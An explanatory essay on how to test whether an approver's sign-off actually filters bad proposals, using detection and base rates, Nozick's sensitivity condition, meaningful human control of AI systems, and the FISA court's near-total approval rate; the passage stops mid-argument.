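# Testing whether human approval is meaningful: would the approver have rejected a bad proposal?

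## What a rubber stamp is and why approval rates mislead

Many institutions let a proposal go ahead only after a particular person or body, the *approver*, has agreed to it. Police officers who want to search a house apply to a judge, scientists who want to experiment on people submit their protocol to an ethics board, and a programmer using an AI coding agent may have to click "approve" before the agent deletes a file. Approval protects against bad proposals only if the approver would refuse them, so testing whether human approval is meaningful means finding out whether they would.

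An approver is there to give a second judgment, from someone who does not share the proposer's stake in the answer. The US Supreme Court, for example, has long insisted that a "neutral and detached magistrate" decide whether the police have grounds for a search, because an officer pursuing a suspect has every incentive to find the grounds sufficient. The magistrate applies a standard, probable cause, which means roughly that the facts make it fairly likely the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A *bad proposal* is one that the approver ought to refuse under the relevant standard, so a warrant application without probable cause is bad even if the search finds drugs.

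### The charge of rubber-stamping

A rubber stamp was originally a piece of office equipment. Merriam-Webster's *rubber-stamp* entry dates the noun to 1873 and the verb to 1893, and defines the verb as approving something "as a matter of routine or at the command of another". A person accused of rubber-stamping may therefore be failing to examine proposals, or may not be free to refuse them. The difference matters little for testing. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a proposal that one would have approved even if it had been bad. An approver has *counterfactual sensitivity* to a stated kind of badness if they would have refused the proposal had it been bad in that way.

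A Mississippi judge once admitted under oath to rubber-stamping a warrant. Police had found a large quantity of marijuana in the trunk of Jerry McCommon's car, and the defense challenged the warrant. Justice William Brennan recounts the hearing in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McCommon v. Mississippi* (1985). Counsel asked the judge whether he would still have signed the warrant if the police had left out a certain statement, or if he had known it to be false. "Certainly," the judge answered. He had relied on the word of two sworn officers, and he thought it his duty to help them. His approval was a rubber stamp because he would have signed even in these hypothetical cases.

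The judge's approval may still have been correct. According to the dissent on FindLaw, the Mississippi Supreme Court held that the police did have probable cause, and the state argued that the judge's attitude therefore made no difference. Brennan thought it mattered a great deal, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. If the state court was right about probable cause, this warrant did not authorize a bad search, but the judge would still give no protection to the next person whose accusers put a false statement in an affidavit.

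British data protection law makes the same distinction. It restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone, and a firm cannot escape the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the machine produces. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, requires human involvement that is "active and not just a token gesture". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated decision-making) says the reviewer must take the relevant data into account and have the authority to change the outcome while that is still possible. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers who used automated recruitment tools believed their staff had a meaningful part in the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was in practice deciding alone.

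Outsiders rarely get to question an approver under oath, so critics usually cite the *approval rate*, the share of submitted proposals that the approver approves. Ava Kofman reported in the *New Yorker* in November 2025 that critics call committees that review experiments rubber stamps, not least because they approve as many as 98% of proposals. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, has drawn the same criticism for approving nearly every request. But a high approval rate shows only that refusals were rare. Critics who call an approver a rubber stamp are claiming that it approved proposals it should have rejected, and whether it did depends on how many proposals deserved rejection.

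### Four outcomes and three rates

Every proposal is either bad or sound, and the approver either refuses or approves it, so there are four possible outcomes. Three quantities determine how common each outcome is. The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of submitted proposals that are bad. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of bad proposals that the approver refuses. The *false rejection rate*, *f*, is the share of sound proposals that the approver refuses.

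| | Approver refuses | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad proposal** | Catch: *b* × *d* | Miss: *b* × (1 − *d*) |
| **Sound proposal** | False rejection: (1 − *b*) × *f* | Correct approval: (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*) |

A detection rate of 90% means that the approver rejects nine in ten bad proposals. It is easy to confuse this with the share of rejected proposals that are bad, which may be different.

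Psychologists use the same grid for any task in which people pick a signal out of noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The framework lists things that can keep them from noticing a warning sign, including a badly designed interface, too little time and gaps in training, so an approver with a low detection rate isn't necessarily lazy.

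The rejection rate adds up the "refuses" column. Bad proposals make up a fraction *b* of the pile and the approver refuses a fraction *d* of them. Sound proposals make up the remaining 1 − *b*, and the approver refuses a fraction *f* of those. Hence

rejection rate = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

and the approval rate is one minus this.

Epidemiologists rely on the same identity when they work with medical tests that make mistakes. Illness takes the place of badness, and a positive result takes the place of a refusal. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, rearrange it to recover the true prevalence of a disease from the share of people who test positive. In the notation for approvers, their formula reads

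*b* = (rejection rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

It works only for someone who already knows *d* and *f*. The rejection rate alone gives one equation with three unknowns.

### One approval rate, several approvers

Suppose an approver receives 10,000 proposals and never refuses a sound one, so *f* = 0. If 1% of the proposals are bad and the approver catches 90% of those, the approver refuses 90 bad proposals and approves 10, for an approval rate of 99.1%. If 9% are bad and the approver catches only 10% of them, the approver again refuses 90 and the approval rate is still 99.1%, but 810 bad proposals get through. About 0.1% of the 9,910 approved proposals are bad in the first case, and about 8.2% in the second.

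The general formula for that last figure is *b* × (1 − *d*) divided by the approval rate. Doctors call its complement the negative predictive value, which is the chance that a person who tests negative is healthy. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard expression for the negative predictive value.

Other approvers fit the same approval rate once *f* is free to vary:

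| Approver | Base rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate | Bad share of approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, with few bad proposals | 1% | 90% | 0% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Weak, with many bad proposals | 9% | 10% | 0% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Refuses by lottery | 9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 9% |
| Refuses only sound proposals, there being no others | 0% | undefined | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% |

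The lottery row shows why a general readiness to refuse doesn't protect people without *discrimination*, the approver's ability to tell bad proposals from sound ones. When *d* equals *f*, the rejection rate equals both, whatever the base rate, so it carries no information about how common bad proposals are. Edwards and colleagues make the same point about medical tests and how common a condition is. They add that Rogan and Gladen, in 1978, reserved the word "test" for a process that detects disease better than chance. An approver criticized for a 99.1% approval rate could start refusing one proposal in ten at random. The approval rate would drop to 90%, but bad proposals would be as common among the approved ones as before.

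An approval rate does put some limits on *d* and *f*, though. The rejection rate is a weighted average of the two, so it has to lie between them. If an approver with a 99.1% approval rate does better than chance, the false rejection rate *f* can be at most 0.9%. But the detection rate *d* can be anything from 0.9% to 100%, so the approval rate doesn't show whether the approver would reject most bad proposals.

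If the base rate of bad proposals, *b*, is known from another source, the approval rate limits how high the detection rate can be. Every bad proposal caught is also a refusal, so the detection rate is at most the rejection rate divided by *b*. If an independent review found that 5% of the proposals were bad, an approver who refused only 0.9% of all proposals caught at most 18% of the bad ones. A critic who infers rubber-stamping from a 99.1% approval rate is therefore assuming that bad proposals were much more common than one in a hundred, and a defender is assuming that they were not. They disagree about the quality of the proposals, though they may think they are arguing about the approver's diligence.

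The approver also has some influence over that quality. Proposers who expect a refusal rework the proposal or withhold it, so the approver sees only what proposers thought would pass (a *selection effect*). If an approver catches 90% of bad proposals and never refuses a sound one, the approval rate is 91% when 10% of proposals are bad. It rises to 99.1% once proposers have learned what fails and only 1% of their submissions are bad. The approver is no more lenient than before, and the earlier strictness caused the rise. An approval rate can also conceal changes that the approver demanded before saying yes. Kofman acknowledges, in the sentence about the 98%, that review can meaningfully alter the course of experiments.

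### Other evidence

Epidemiologists estimate *d* and *f* by trying the test on people whose condition they already know. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and for one of 32 without it. Putting those error rates into the formula lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. More than half of the positive results would then be false alarms, because even a small error rate produces many false positives when nearly everyone tested does not have HIV. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Refusals can mislead in the same way. Where bad proposals are rare, a slight tendency to refuse sound ones can account for most refusals, so a refusal does not by itself show that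 the approver caught a bad proposal.

There are three kinds of evidence about approvers. The first is their approval and rejection rates, which are easy to collect. A *rejection-rate audit* checks how often, and in which cases, approvers refuse. The second is an audit of past decisions, in which another reviewer rereads old proposals, including approved ones, and judges which the approver should have refused. The third is the *seeded error*, a known flaw that a tester plants in a proposal to see whether the approver catches it. The share of seeded errors caught measures the approver's detection rate for flaws of that kind.

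The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organizations in *Human review* to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI system, and why, and to test samples of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which a tester supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. An earlier ICO post, as summarized in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), asked firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a reviewer of a very good system should agree with it nearly all the time.

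Whether human approval is meaningful has become a pressing question with AI agents, which ask for approval so often that people pay less attention over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a bank's staff approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the bank's policy describes. The paper recommends that banks support any claim of human approval with rejection rates, sampled review quality and tests with planted errors, among other measures.

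*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the same three kinds of evidence. It also suggests that when people disagree with an agent less over time, they may be growing more acquiescent rather than the agent getting better. Either explanation fits the identity, since *b* × *d* shrinks both when the agent makes fewer bad proposals and when people miss more of them. Acquiescence is more likely if the agent's tasks have been getting harder over the same period, because bad proposals are then less likely to have become rarer.

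## Whether the approver would have said no

Nobody can directly observe what an approver would have done with a different proposal, so approval rates, audits and planted errors are indirect evidence of it. The answer depends on which proposal is substituted, because an approver may notice one kind of flaw and miss another. A definition of sensitivity therefore has to specify the kind of flaw.

### The definition

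An approver using a given procedure is *counterfactually sensitive* to a class of bad proposals if they would have rejected the proposal had it belonged to that class.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity has to approve every large payment. She approves a payment if the amounts on the invoice and purchase order match. This morning she approved a legitimate payment of £4,000. If the supplier had billed £40,000 by mistake, she would have seen the mismatch and refused, so her approval is a meaningful check on billing errors. But if a dishonest employee had invented the supplier and forged both documents, the amounts would have matched and she would have approved the payment. However carefully she compares the amounts, she can't protect the charity from that kind of fraud.

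The definition contains a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers often explain counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone. Roughly, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds when, among the worlds where A is true, B is true in those most like the actual world. Less similar worlds don't matter. The treasurer would have missed the £40,000 error if the building had been on fire, but it wasn't, so she still counts as sensitive to billing errors.

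People also slip on ordinary days. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, add the words "most probably" to a similar condition on beliefs, because an unlikely mistake may happen in a world that resembles ours just as closely as the worlds without it. A graded definition goes further and states the probability. Suppose that a class of bad proposals contains several kinds of flaw. Let *w*₁ be the share of the class that has the first flaw and *d*₁ the probability that the approver, following the usual procedure, refuses a proposal with that flaw, and so on for the others. The approver's sensitivity to the whole mixture is

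*s* = *w*₁ × *d*₁ + *w*₂ × *d*₂ + …

Suppose the treasurer catches 95% of billing errors and 2% of invented suppliers. If nine in ten bad payments are billing errors, *s* is 85.7%. If nine in ten are invented suppliers, *s* is 11.3%, although her habits are the same. The detection rate is *s* for the mixture of bad proposals that people actually submit, so a tester who uses a different mixture will get a different number.

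### Nozick's condition on knowledge

The definition adapts an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981. In the abridged version, *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), he asks what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge. Good evidence is not enough. Suppose a man has strong evidence that one of the two people in his office owns a Ford. That person no longer owns one, but the other, a stranger, does. The man's belief that someone in his office owns a Ford is true and well supported, but he is right by luck. Nozick's proposal is that a person knows something when four conditions hold:

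1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If it were true, the person would believe it.

The man with the Ford belief fails condition 3, because he would have believed the same thing if the stranger had owned a Toyota. Nozick means condition 4 to cover slightly different circumstances in which the thing is still true, though it looks redundant after the first two conditions. He says the belief *tracks* the truth when conditions 3 and 4 both hold.

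If we replace believing with approving, and the claim in question is that the proposal is sound, Condition 3 becomes counterfactual sensitivity without the restriction to a class. The Mississippi judge failed this condition, even if the warrant he signed was sound.

The restriction to a class addresses a difficulty that Nozick discusses. Henry drives through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the region is full of papier-mâché imitations that he could not have told from real barns. Nozick concludes that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, since if it had not been one, it might well have been an imitation. If all the imitations had been in another country, he might have known. When no class is named, the answer to "would she have refused if the payment had been bad?" depends on the surroundings in the same way. In an honest office, the bad payment most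 likely to have reached the treasurer is a billing error. If a colleague is already forging suppliers, it may well be a forgery, and naming the class makes clear which kind of bad payment the question is about.

Whoever runs the test must also choose what to hold fixed. Comesaña's *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* retells Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees her grandson and concludes that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and she would still believe he was well. Yet she seems to know that he is well, so Nozick holds her method fixed and asks only what she would believe if she looked at him when he was ill.

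Whether an approver would have stopped a bad payment can depend on whether we assume it would have reached her. Suppose an employee with a dubious payment would wait until the treasurer went on holiday, when her deputy signs everything. The treasurer would refuse the payment if she saw it, but the employee would avoid her and the charity would pay. Testing her on payments she actually sees is the right way to assess her skill, but a charity that wants to know how well its approval requirement protects it has to count how payments are routed as part of the procedure.

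### Safety

Many philosophers gave up Nozick's condition because it seems to deny knowledge to people who have it. In one counterexample Comesaña describes, someone leaves a glass of ice water outside in Tucson at noon in July. Two hours later he believes, without looking, that the ice has melted. Surely he knows this. But if the ice had somehow not melted, he would still have believed that it had.

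Ernest Sosa proposed a rival condition, *safety*, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Safety resembles the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two are not equivalent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with an example from David Lewis. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, because he may have stayed home only to avoid her.

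An approver's yes is safe if the approver could not easily have said it, in the same way, to a bad proposal. A rubber stamp, who approves everything, can meet this standard if the proposer is reliable. If one in a thousand proposals is bad, 0.1% of the rubber stamp's approvals are bad, about the same as for the sharp approver in the earlier table. If the proposers became careless and 10% of proposals were bad, 10% of the rubber stamp's approvals would be bad, compared with about 1.1% of the sharp approver's. Safety depends on both the proposer and the approver, whereas sensitivity to a fixed class of flaws depends on the approver and the procedure.

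Zalabardo (2016) argues that some beliefs that are not knowledge pass the safety test but fail the sensitivity test. In a well-known kind of case, Enoch and colleagues compare two people who each believe their lottery ticket has lost. One relies only on the odds, which are a million to one. The other has seen the winning numbers in a newspaper, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Most people would say only the newspaper reader knows that the ticket lost. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same.

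An approver who signs because this proposer is nearly always right is like the person relying on the odds. The confidence may be justified, and if the ice-water example is sound, it may even amount to knowledge. But such an approver still gives no protection when the proposer gets one wrong. The counterexamples to Nozick therefore matter little here, because they concern only whether someone can know a thing without being sensitive to its falsity.

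### Recognizing a flaw and acting on it

Approvers can also fail after they notice the flaw. The treasurer may see that an invoice is ten times too high and approve it anyway because the director is standing at her desk. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998) makes a similar distinction between recognizing a reason and reacting to it, and sets a stricter standard for recognition. Fischer's earlier *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* draws an analogy between responsiveness to reasons and Nozick's account of knowledge.

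On the account described in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008), people have the control that responsibility requires if they act from a decision-making mechanism that is their own and "moderately" responsive to reasons. The reasons they would recognize must form an understandable pattern. Someone who buys a $50 concert ticket should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If she could see this about $5 million but not about $6 million, something would be wrong with her. To count as reacting to reasons, she needs only one possible scenario in which she recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it.

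An approver plainly needs to be willing to say no in more than one scenario. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Marcia, who is depressed and fails to pick up a friend at the airport, though she knows she promised. She would have left the apartment for a million dollars, or if it had been on fire, so she meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard. Coates and Swenson think she is responsible, but less so than Thomas, who broke the same promise to watch a film. They think the degree of responsibility depends partly on how similar the actual world is to the nearest possible world in which the person does react. A treasurer who would defy the director only to save the charity from bankruptcy may be responsible for what she signs, but she will stop very few bad payments.

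If an approver refuses bad proposals only after spotting the flaw, their detection rate is the probability that they notice the flaw multiplied by the probability that they then refuse. Someone who notices 90% of flaws but gives in to pressure half the time has a detection rate of 45%, and so does someone who notices 45% and never gives in. More training might help the second person, but the first needs a boss who puts less pressure on them to approve.

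### Tracking and meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but had no account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on Nozick and on Fischer and Ravizza. They propose two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole decision-making system, including both people and machines, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

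They illustrate tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did very well, but someone who examined how it worked found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A human approver can make the same mistake. Suppose the treasurer refuses invoices that look sloppy. She will catch most fraudsters as long as they are sloppy, but a tidy one will get through because she is responding to untidiness rather than fraud.

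Tracking is a broader idea than sensitivity in approvers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a weapon could be under meaningful human control even if nobody approved each attack, provided that its designers and commanders had made sure it would respond to the right reasons. They also deny that having a person in the loop is enough for control, since that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light goes on. Control can also serve bad ends, because a weapon that a commander knowingly uses for an unlawful attack is still responding to the commander's reasons. Counterfactual sensitivity, by contrast, has a built-in standard, because a proposal counts as bad only if the approver ought to refuse it.

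### Time, understanding, authority and influence

An approver's review time is easier to measure than what they would have refused, but a longer review is not necessarily a better one. A pharmacist may need only two seconds to refuse a tenfold overdose of a familiar drug, while a committee can spend an afternoon on a dangerous plan and discuss only its formatting. Approvers need enough time to read the proposal, but beyond that, more time helps only if they spend it looking for serious flaws.

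Understanding a proposal especially helps an approver catch flaws that nobody foresaw. But an approver can reject some bad proposals without understanding them, as when a clerk with a checklist refuses every contract that lacks a signature. An approver can also understand what is wrong with a proposal and still approve it, as an expert might do to keep her job.

The ICO requires reviewers to have authority, which gives them permission to refuse. The Mississippi judge had all the authority he needed. Authority is different from actual influence on events, and an approver can have influence without distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. For example, an approver who tosses a coin to decide which proposals to refuse has a great deal of influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise hold that people may make a substantial causal contribution and still lack meaningful control if they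 cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or cannot appreciate what the machine can do.

### Hard cases

A treasurer who refuses every payment is sensitive to every class of bad payment, so *s* is 100% for any mixture of flaws. Her refusals protect the charity from fraud, but they also prevent it from paying its staff. She lacks a counterpart to Nozick's condition 4, the disposition to approve a proposal when it is sound. One could add this condition to the definition of sensitivity, but it is clearer to keep the two separate and report the false rejection rate as well, because an organization may reasonably accept many false rejections to avoid one disaster.

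A careful approver whose proposer has never erred will have refused nothing, just like a rubber stamp. Her detection rate is undefined because she has seen no bad proposals, but it can still be true that she would have refused one. Her ability to catch errors has protected nobody yet, and its value depends on how likely the proposer is to err in future. Somebody would have to give her a bad proposal to find out how she responds.

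An average catch rate can mislead when an approver catches small errors but misses serious ones. Suppose a charity's treasurer catches 95% of billing errors and 2% of invented suppliers, and that nine in ten bad payments are billing errors and the rest are to invented suppliers. She stops 86% of the bad payments. But if a billing error costs the charity £5,000 and an invented supplier costs £50,000, she prevents only 46% of the losses.

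Todd and Tognazzini use a similar kind of local blindness against Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Their character Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about yours. He seems to recognize reasons regularly enough to satisfy the theory, yet it seems wrong to hold him responsible for slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini add that Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason, such as all reasons having to do with pain, in answer to the possible objection that anyone who recognizes one reason of a type can recognize them all. They conclude that the theory should at least require the ability to recognize the reason that is actually present. Likewise, an approver's success at catching one type of flaw is weak evidence that they would catch another, and they have to be sensitive to the flaw that the proposal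 might really have.

Suppose the treasurer approves whatever the bookkeeper has checked. If the bookkeeper would have sent back a bad invoice, the treasurer would not have approved it, so she is indirectly sensitive to bad invoices. This isn't necessarily improper. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who should make sure before takeoff that the aircraft will let him do his duty, but must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that assurance.

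But the treasurer's approval adds nothing to the bookkeeper's. If the bookkeeper catches 80% of bad invoices, the two of them together catch 80%. If the treasurer made her own check and caught 80% of what the bookkeeper missed, they would catch 96%. Zach Barnett makes the general point about expert opinion that if one can predict with certainty that two thinkers will agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone. An opinion formed under someone else's influence can still have some value. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Alvin Goldman's argument for a principle to the contrary, and a treasurer who usually defers but telephones when an invoice looks odd will catch a few more bad ones. The worst arrangement is for the bookkeeper to rely on the treasurer too, so that neither of them checks.

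Sensitivity can also be real and useless. Suppose that the treasurer refuses 90% of bad invoices, but the director overrules her half the time and pays them anyway. Her sensitivity is 90%, because it concerns what she would have said, but she stops only 45% of the bad payments:

share stopped = detection rate × share of those refusals that hold.

A last group of cases involves someone who would have stepped in if needed. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes an imagined case in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to force the decision if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt argues that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though he could not have done otherwise.

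Suppose an auditor rereads everything the treasurer approves and would block any fraudulent payment. The treasurer approves a sound invoice without reading it, and the auditor has no reason to act. Had the invoice been fraudulent, the treasurer would still have approved it, but the auditor would have blocked the payment. So the treasurer's approval is a rubber stamp, even though the charity is protected. If Frankfurt is right, a back-up that doesn't act makes no difference to responsibility, though it can determine whether the charity is protected. A tester who plants a false invoice and sees that no money leaves the bank therefore needs to find out who stopped the payment.

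The person in the background may also be on the proposer's side. Comesaña discusses Linda Zagzebski's example of an expert wine taster who correctly identifies a 1994 Château Margaux. A device in her head would have made her give that answer whatever the wine was, but it stayed idle because she was about to give it anyway. Zagzebski and Comesaña agree that she knows what she is drinking. Suppose the treasurer approves a sound invoice on its merits while the director waits outside, ready to bully her into signing if she hesitates. His presence doesn't make her judgment any worse, but her judgment doesn't protect the charity, because she would have signed a bad invoice too. She is sensitive if we hold fixed only her own method of checking, but not if we count the director as part of the procedure.

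Some philosophers reply to Frankfurt that Jones still has a small freedom, because he could have shown the sign of hesitation that would have made Black intervene. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of lecture notes, describes this "flicker of freedom" response. Whether or not it succeeds as philosophy, it suggests a remedy for the treasurer. If she has to write down her verdict before the director hears of it, there will be a record of what she would have done without him.

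### The argument that insensitive approval is empty

The complaint against rubber stamps rests on an argument that one can set out in steps:

1. An organization requires approval in order to filter proposals, which means stopping bad ones while letting sound ones through.
2. Requiring approval filters out a class of bad proposals only if it makes them less likely to go ahead.
3. It makes them less likely to go ahead only if the approver would refuse some of them.
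4. An approver with no sensitivity to the class would refuse none of them.
5. So requiring that person's approval does not filter out the class.
6. Approval is empty if it does not do what the organization requires it for.
7. So approval without sensitivity is empty.

Step 4 is true by definition if "no sensitivity" means that *s* is zero. Few approvers have zero sensitivity, and for the rest the conclusion has to be a matter of degree. An approver who catches 2% of invented suppliers is filtering, but very badly. How much sensitivity is enough depends on the harm at stake and how much work checking takes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say much the same about tracking, where they expect people to set a reliability threshold that suits the purpose. Step 2 is only a minimum requirement, since random refusal meets it without filtering anything.

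The more serious disagreements are about steps 1 and 3. Organizations may want approval for other purposes, and an approver may reduce the number of bad proposals without refusing any.

Approval can assign responsibility. When an engineer signs the drawings for a bridge, everyone knows she has to answer for them, even if she would have signed worse ones. Choosing not to check them doesn't excuse her. Philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as with a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the outcome.

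This defense works only for approvers who could have found the flaw. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it may be unfair, and hard to enforce in court, to hold people responsible when they lacked the relevant knowledge, capacity or opportunity. Strict liability requires much less, since it can make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. But for the engineer to be blamed, she must at least have been able to recognize a bad proposal and reject it. If her organization gave her five minutes and no calculations, it is mostly using her as a scapegoat.

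Consent is different. When a homeowner lets a police officer look around without a warrant, the permission is hers to give, and it is valid even if she would also have allowed a longer search. Her own wishes may be the only standard for whether she should have refused. Something like sensitivity still matters, because if she would have said yes even to a search she didn't want, for example out of fear, her consent is a poor sort of consent. But when a judge approves a warrant, the person whose house the police will search hasn't agreed to anything, and needs the judge to be capable of refusing.

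Deterrence is the best objection to step 3. If employees expect the treasurer to catch false invoices, they may never submit any, and she will protect the charity without refusing a single payment. Suppose that a fraudster gains *G* if a false invoice gets through and loses *L* if the treasurer refuses it. Submitting it is a losing bet if the fraudster thinks the treasurer's detection rate is higher than

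*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss from getting caught is three times the gain from success, an expected detection rate of just over 25% is enough to deter fraud. An approver who would miss most frauds might therefore still deter nearly all of them.

Still, the fraudster is responding to a belief about the treasurer's sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues make a similar connection in law. They argue that courts should be wary of statistical evidence because of the incentives it creates, and that these incentives depend on the same sort of counterfactuals as sensitivity does. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) cites related work by Enoch and Fisher, according to which insensitive evidence can give wrongdoers a perverse incentive. People have less reason to obey the law if the verdict will be the same whatever they do, just as a proposer who is certain of approval has less reason to improve the proposal.

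An insensitive approver can deter people by bluffing, as a dummy security camera does, but only until someone submits a bad proposal and sees it approved. The deterrence lasts longer if people can be punished later for lying to the approver. A police officer who swears to a false affidavit risks prosecution for perjury even if the judge who receives it would sign anything, and may tell the truth for that reason. In that case the oath and the prospect of a later investigation deter the lie, so a clerk with no power to refuse could administer the oath just as well.

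Approval can therefore have some value even when the approver isn't sensitive, and sensitivity doesn't guarantee that it has any. An approver must be sensitive to stop bad proposals by refusing them, but the refusals must also take effect. An organization can defend an insensitive approver on grounds of responsibility, consent or deterrence, but it can't also claim that the approver is checking for the flaws in question.

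## What the FISA court's near-total approval rate shows

Critics of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court have cited its approval rate for years, and the official record is detailed enough to check how much can be inferred from it. Congress created the court through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after a controversy over abuses by the intelligence agencies. The FBI normally needs an order from a FISA judge to tap a suspected spy's phone or secretly search his house for foreign intelligence. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the phone or computer the FBI wants to monitor. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can then apply to renew it.

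### A court that hears one side

The court has eleven judges, who also sit on federal district courts. The Chief Justice appoints them for up to seven years, and each week one of them is on duty in Washington. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, explained how the court reviews applications in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, which answered questions from senators. The government must submit a draft, called a proposed application or "read copy", at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that identifies any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, proceed without changes or drop the request.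 If it proceeds, it files a signed final application, and the judge formally rules on that.

Nobody represents the target, and in a routine case the judge hears only from the government. Lawyers call this an *ex parte* proceeding. The obvious reason for it is that a spy who learned of the application would stop using the phone. Walton points out that the statute requires this procedure and that other courts use it for search warrants and wiretaps. Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances, and it must normally appoint one as an adviser, or *amicus curiae*, when an application raises a novel or significant question of law. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven such appointments in 2024, when the court received 352 applications.

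Even judges can find one-sided hearings odd. *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Chin, 2021) describes the government's first appeal against a FISA court ruling, in 2002. The Solicitor General argued against restrictions the court had placed on surveillance, and no opposing party was there to answer him. One of the appeal judges remarked that someone reading the transcript might think the FISA court itself was the adversary.

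Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies submitted 33,900 requests to the court. The judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97%. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 two mass surveillance programs that the court had approved, politicians, journalists and legal scholars cited the rate as a sign that the court was failing to do its job.

### Why the government rarely files a losing application

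Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) argues that the approval rate alone is not meaningful evidence that the court approves applications without real scrutiny. Government lawyers consider how the court is likely to rule when they choose what to file, so the applications it receives are not a random sample of the surveillance the government would like to do.

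He argues that the government has a reason not to file applications it expects to lose. Preparing one takes time, and the Justice Department has complained that the work diverts scarce intelligence experts. Losing also embarrasses lawyers who appear before the same judges repeatedly.

This kind of selection works differently in an ordinary lawsuit, where both sides have a reason to settle and save the cost of a trial if they can foresee the verdict. The cases that reach a judge therefore tend to be the uncertain ones. In an *ex parte* proceeding, the government has no opposing party to settle with and can get its surveillance order only by applying, so it files the applications that are sure to be approved and leaves out those sure to be rejected.

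The government also needs to know which applications the court would approve and which it would reject. Clarke thinks it can predict this unusually well because it has experience from 33,900 earlier requests.

These two points alone don't get us to 99.97%. Suppose that an application costs *C* to prepare, that the surveillance is worth *V* to the government, and that the chance of approval is *p*. Filing is worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

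*p* > *C* / *V*.

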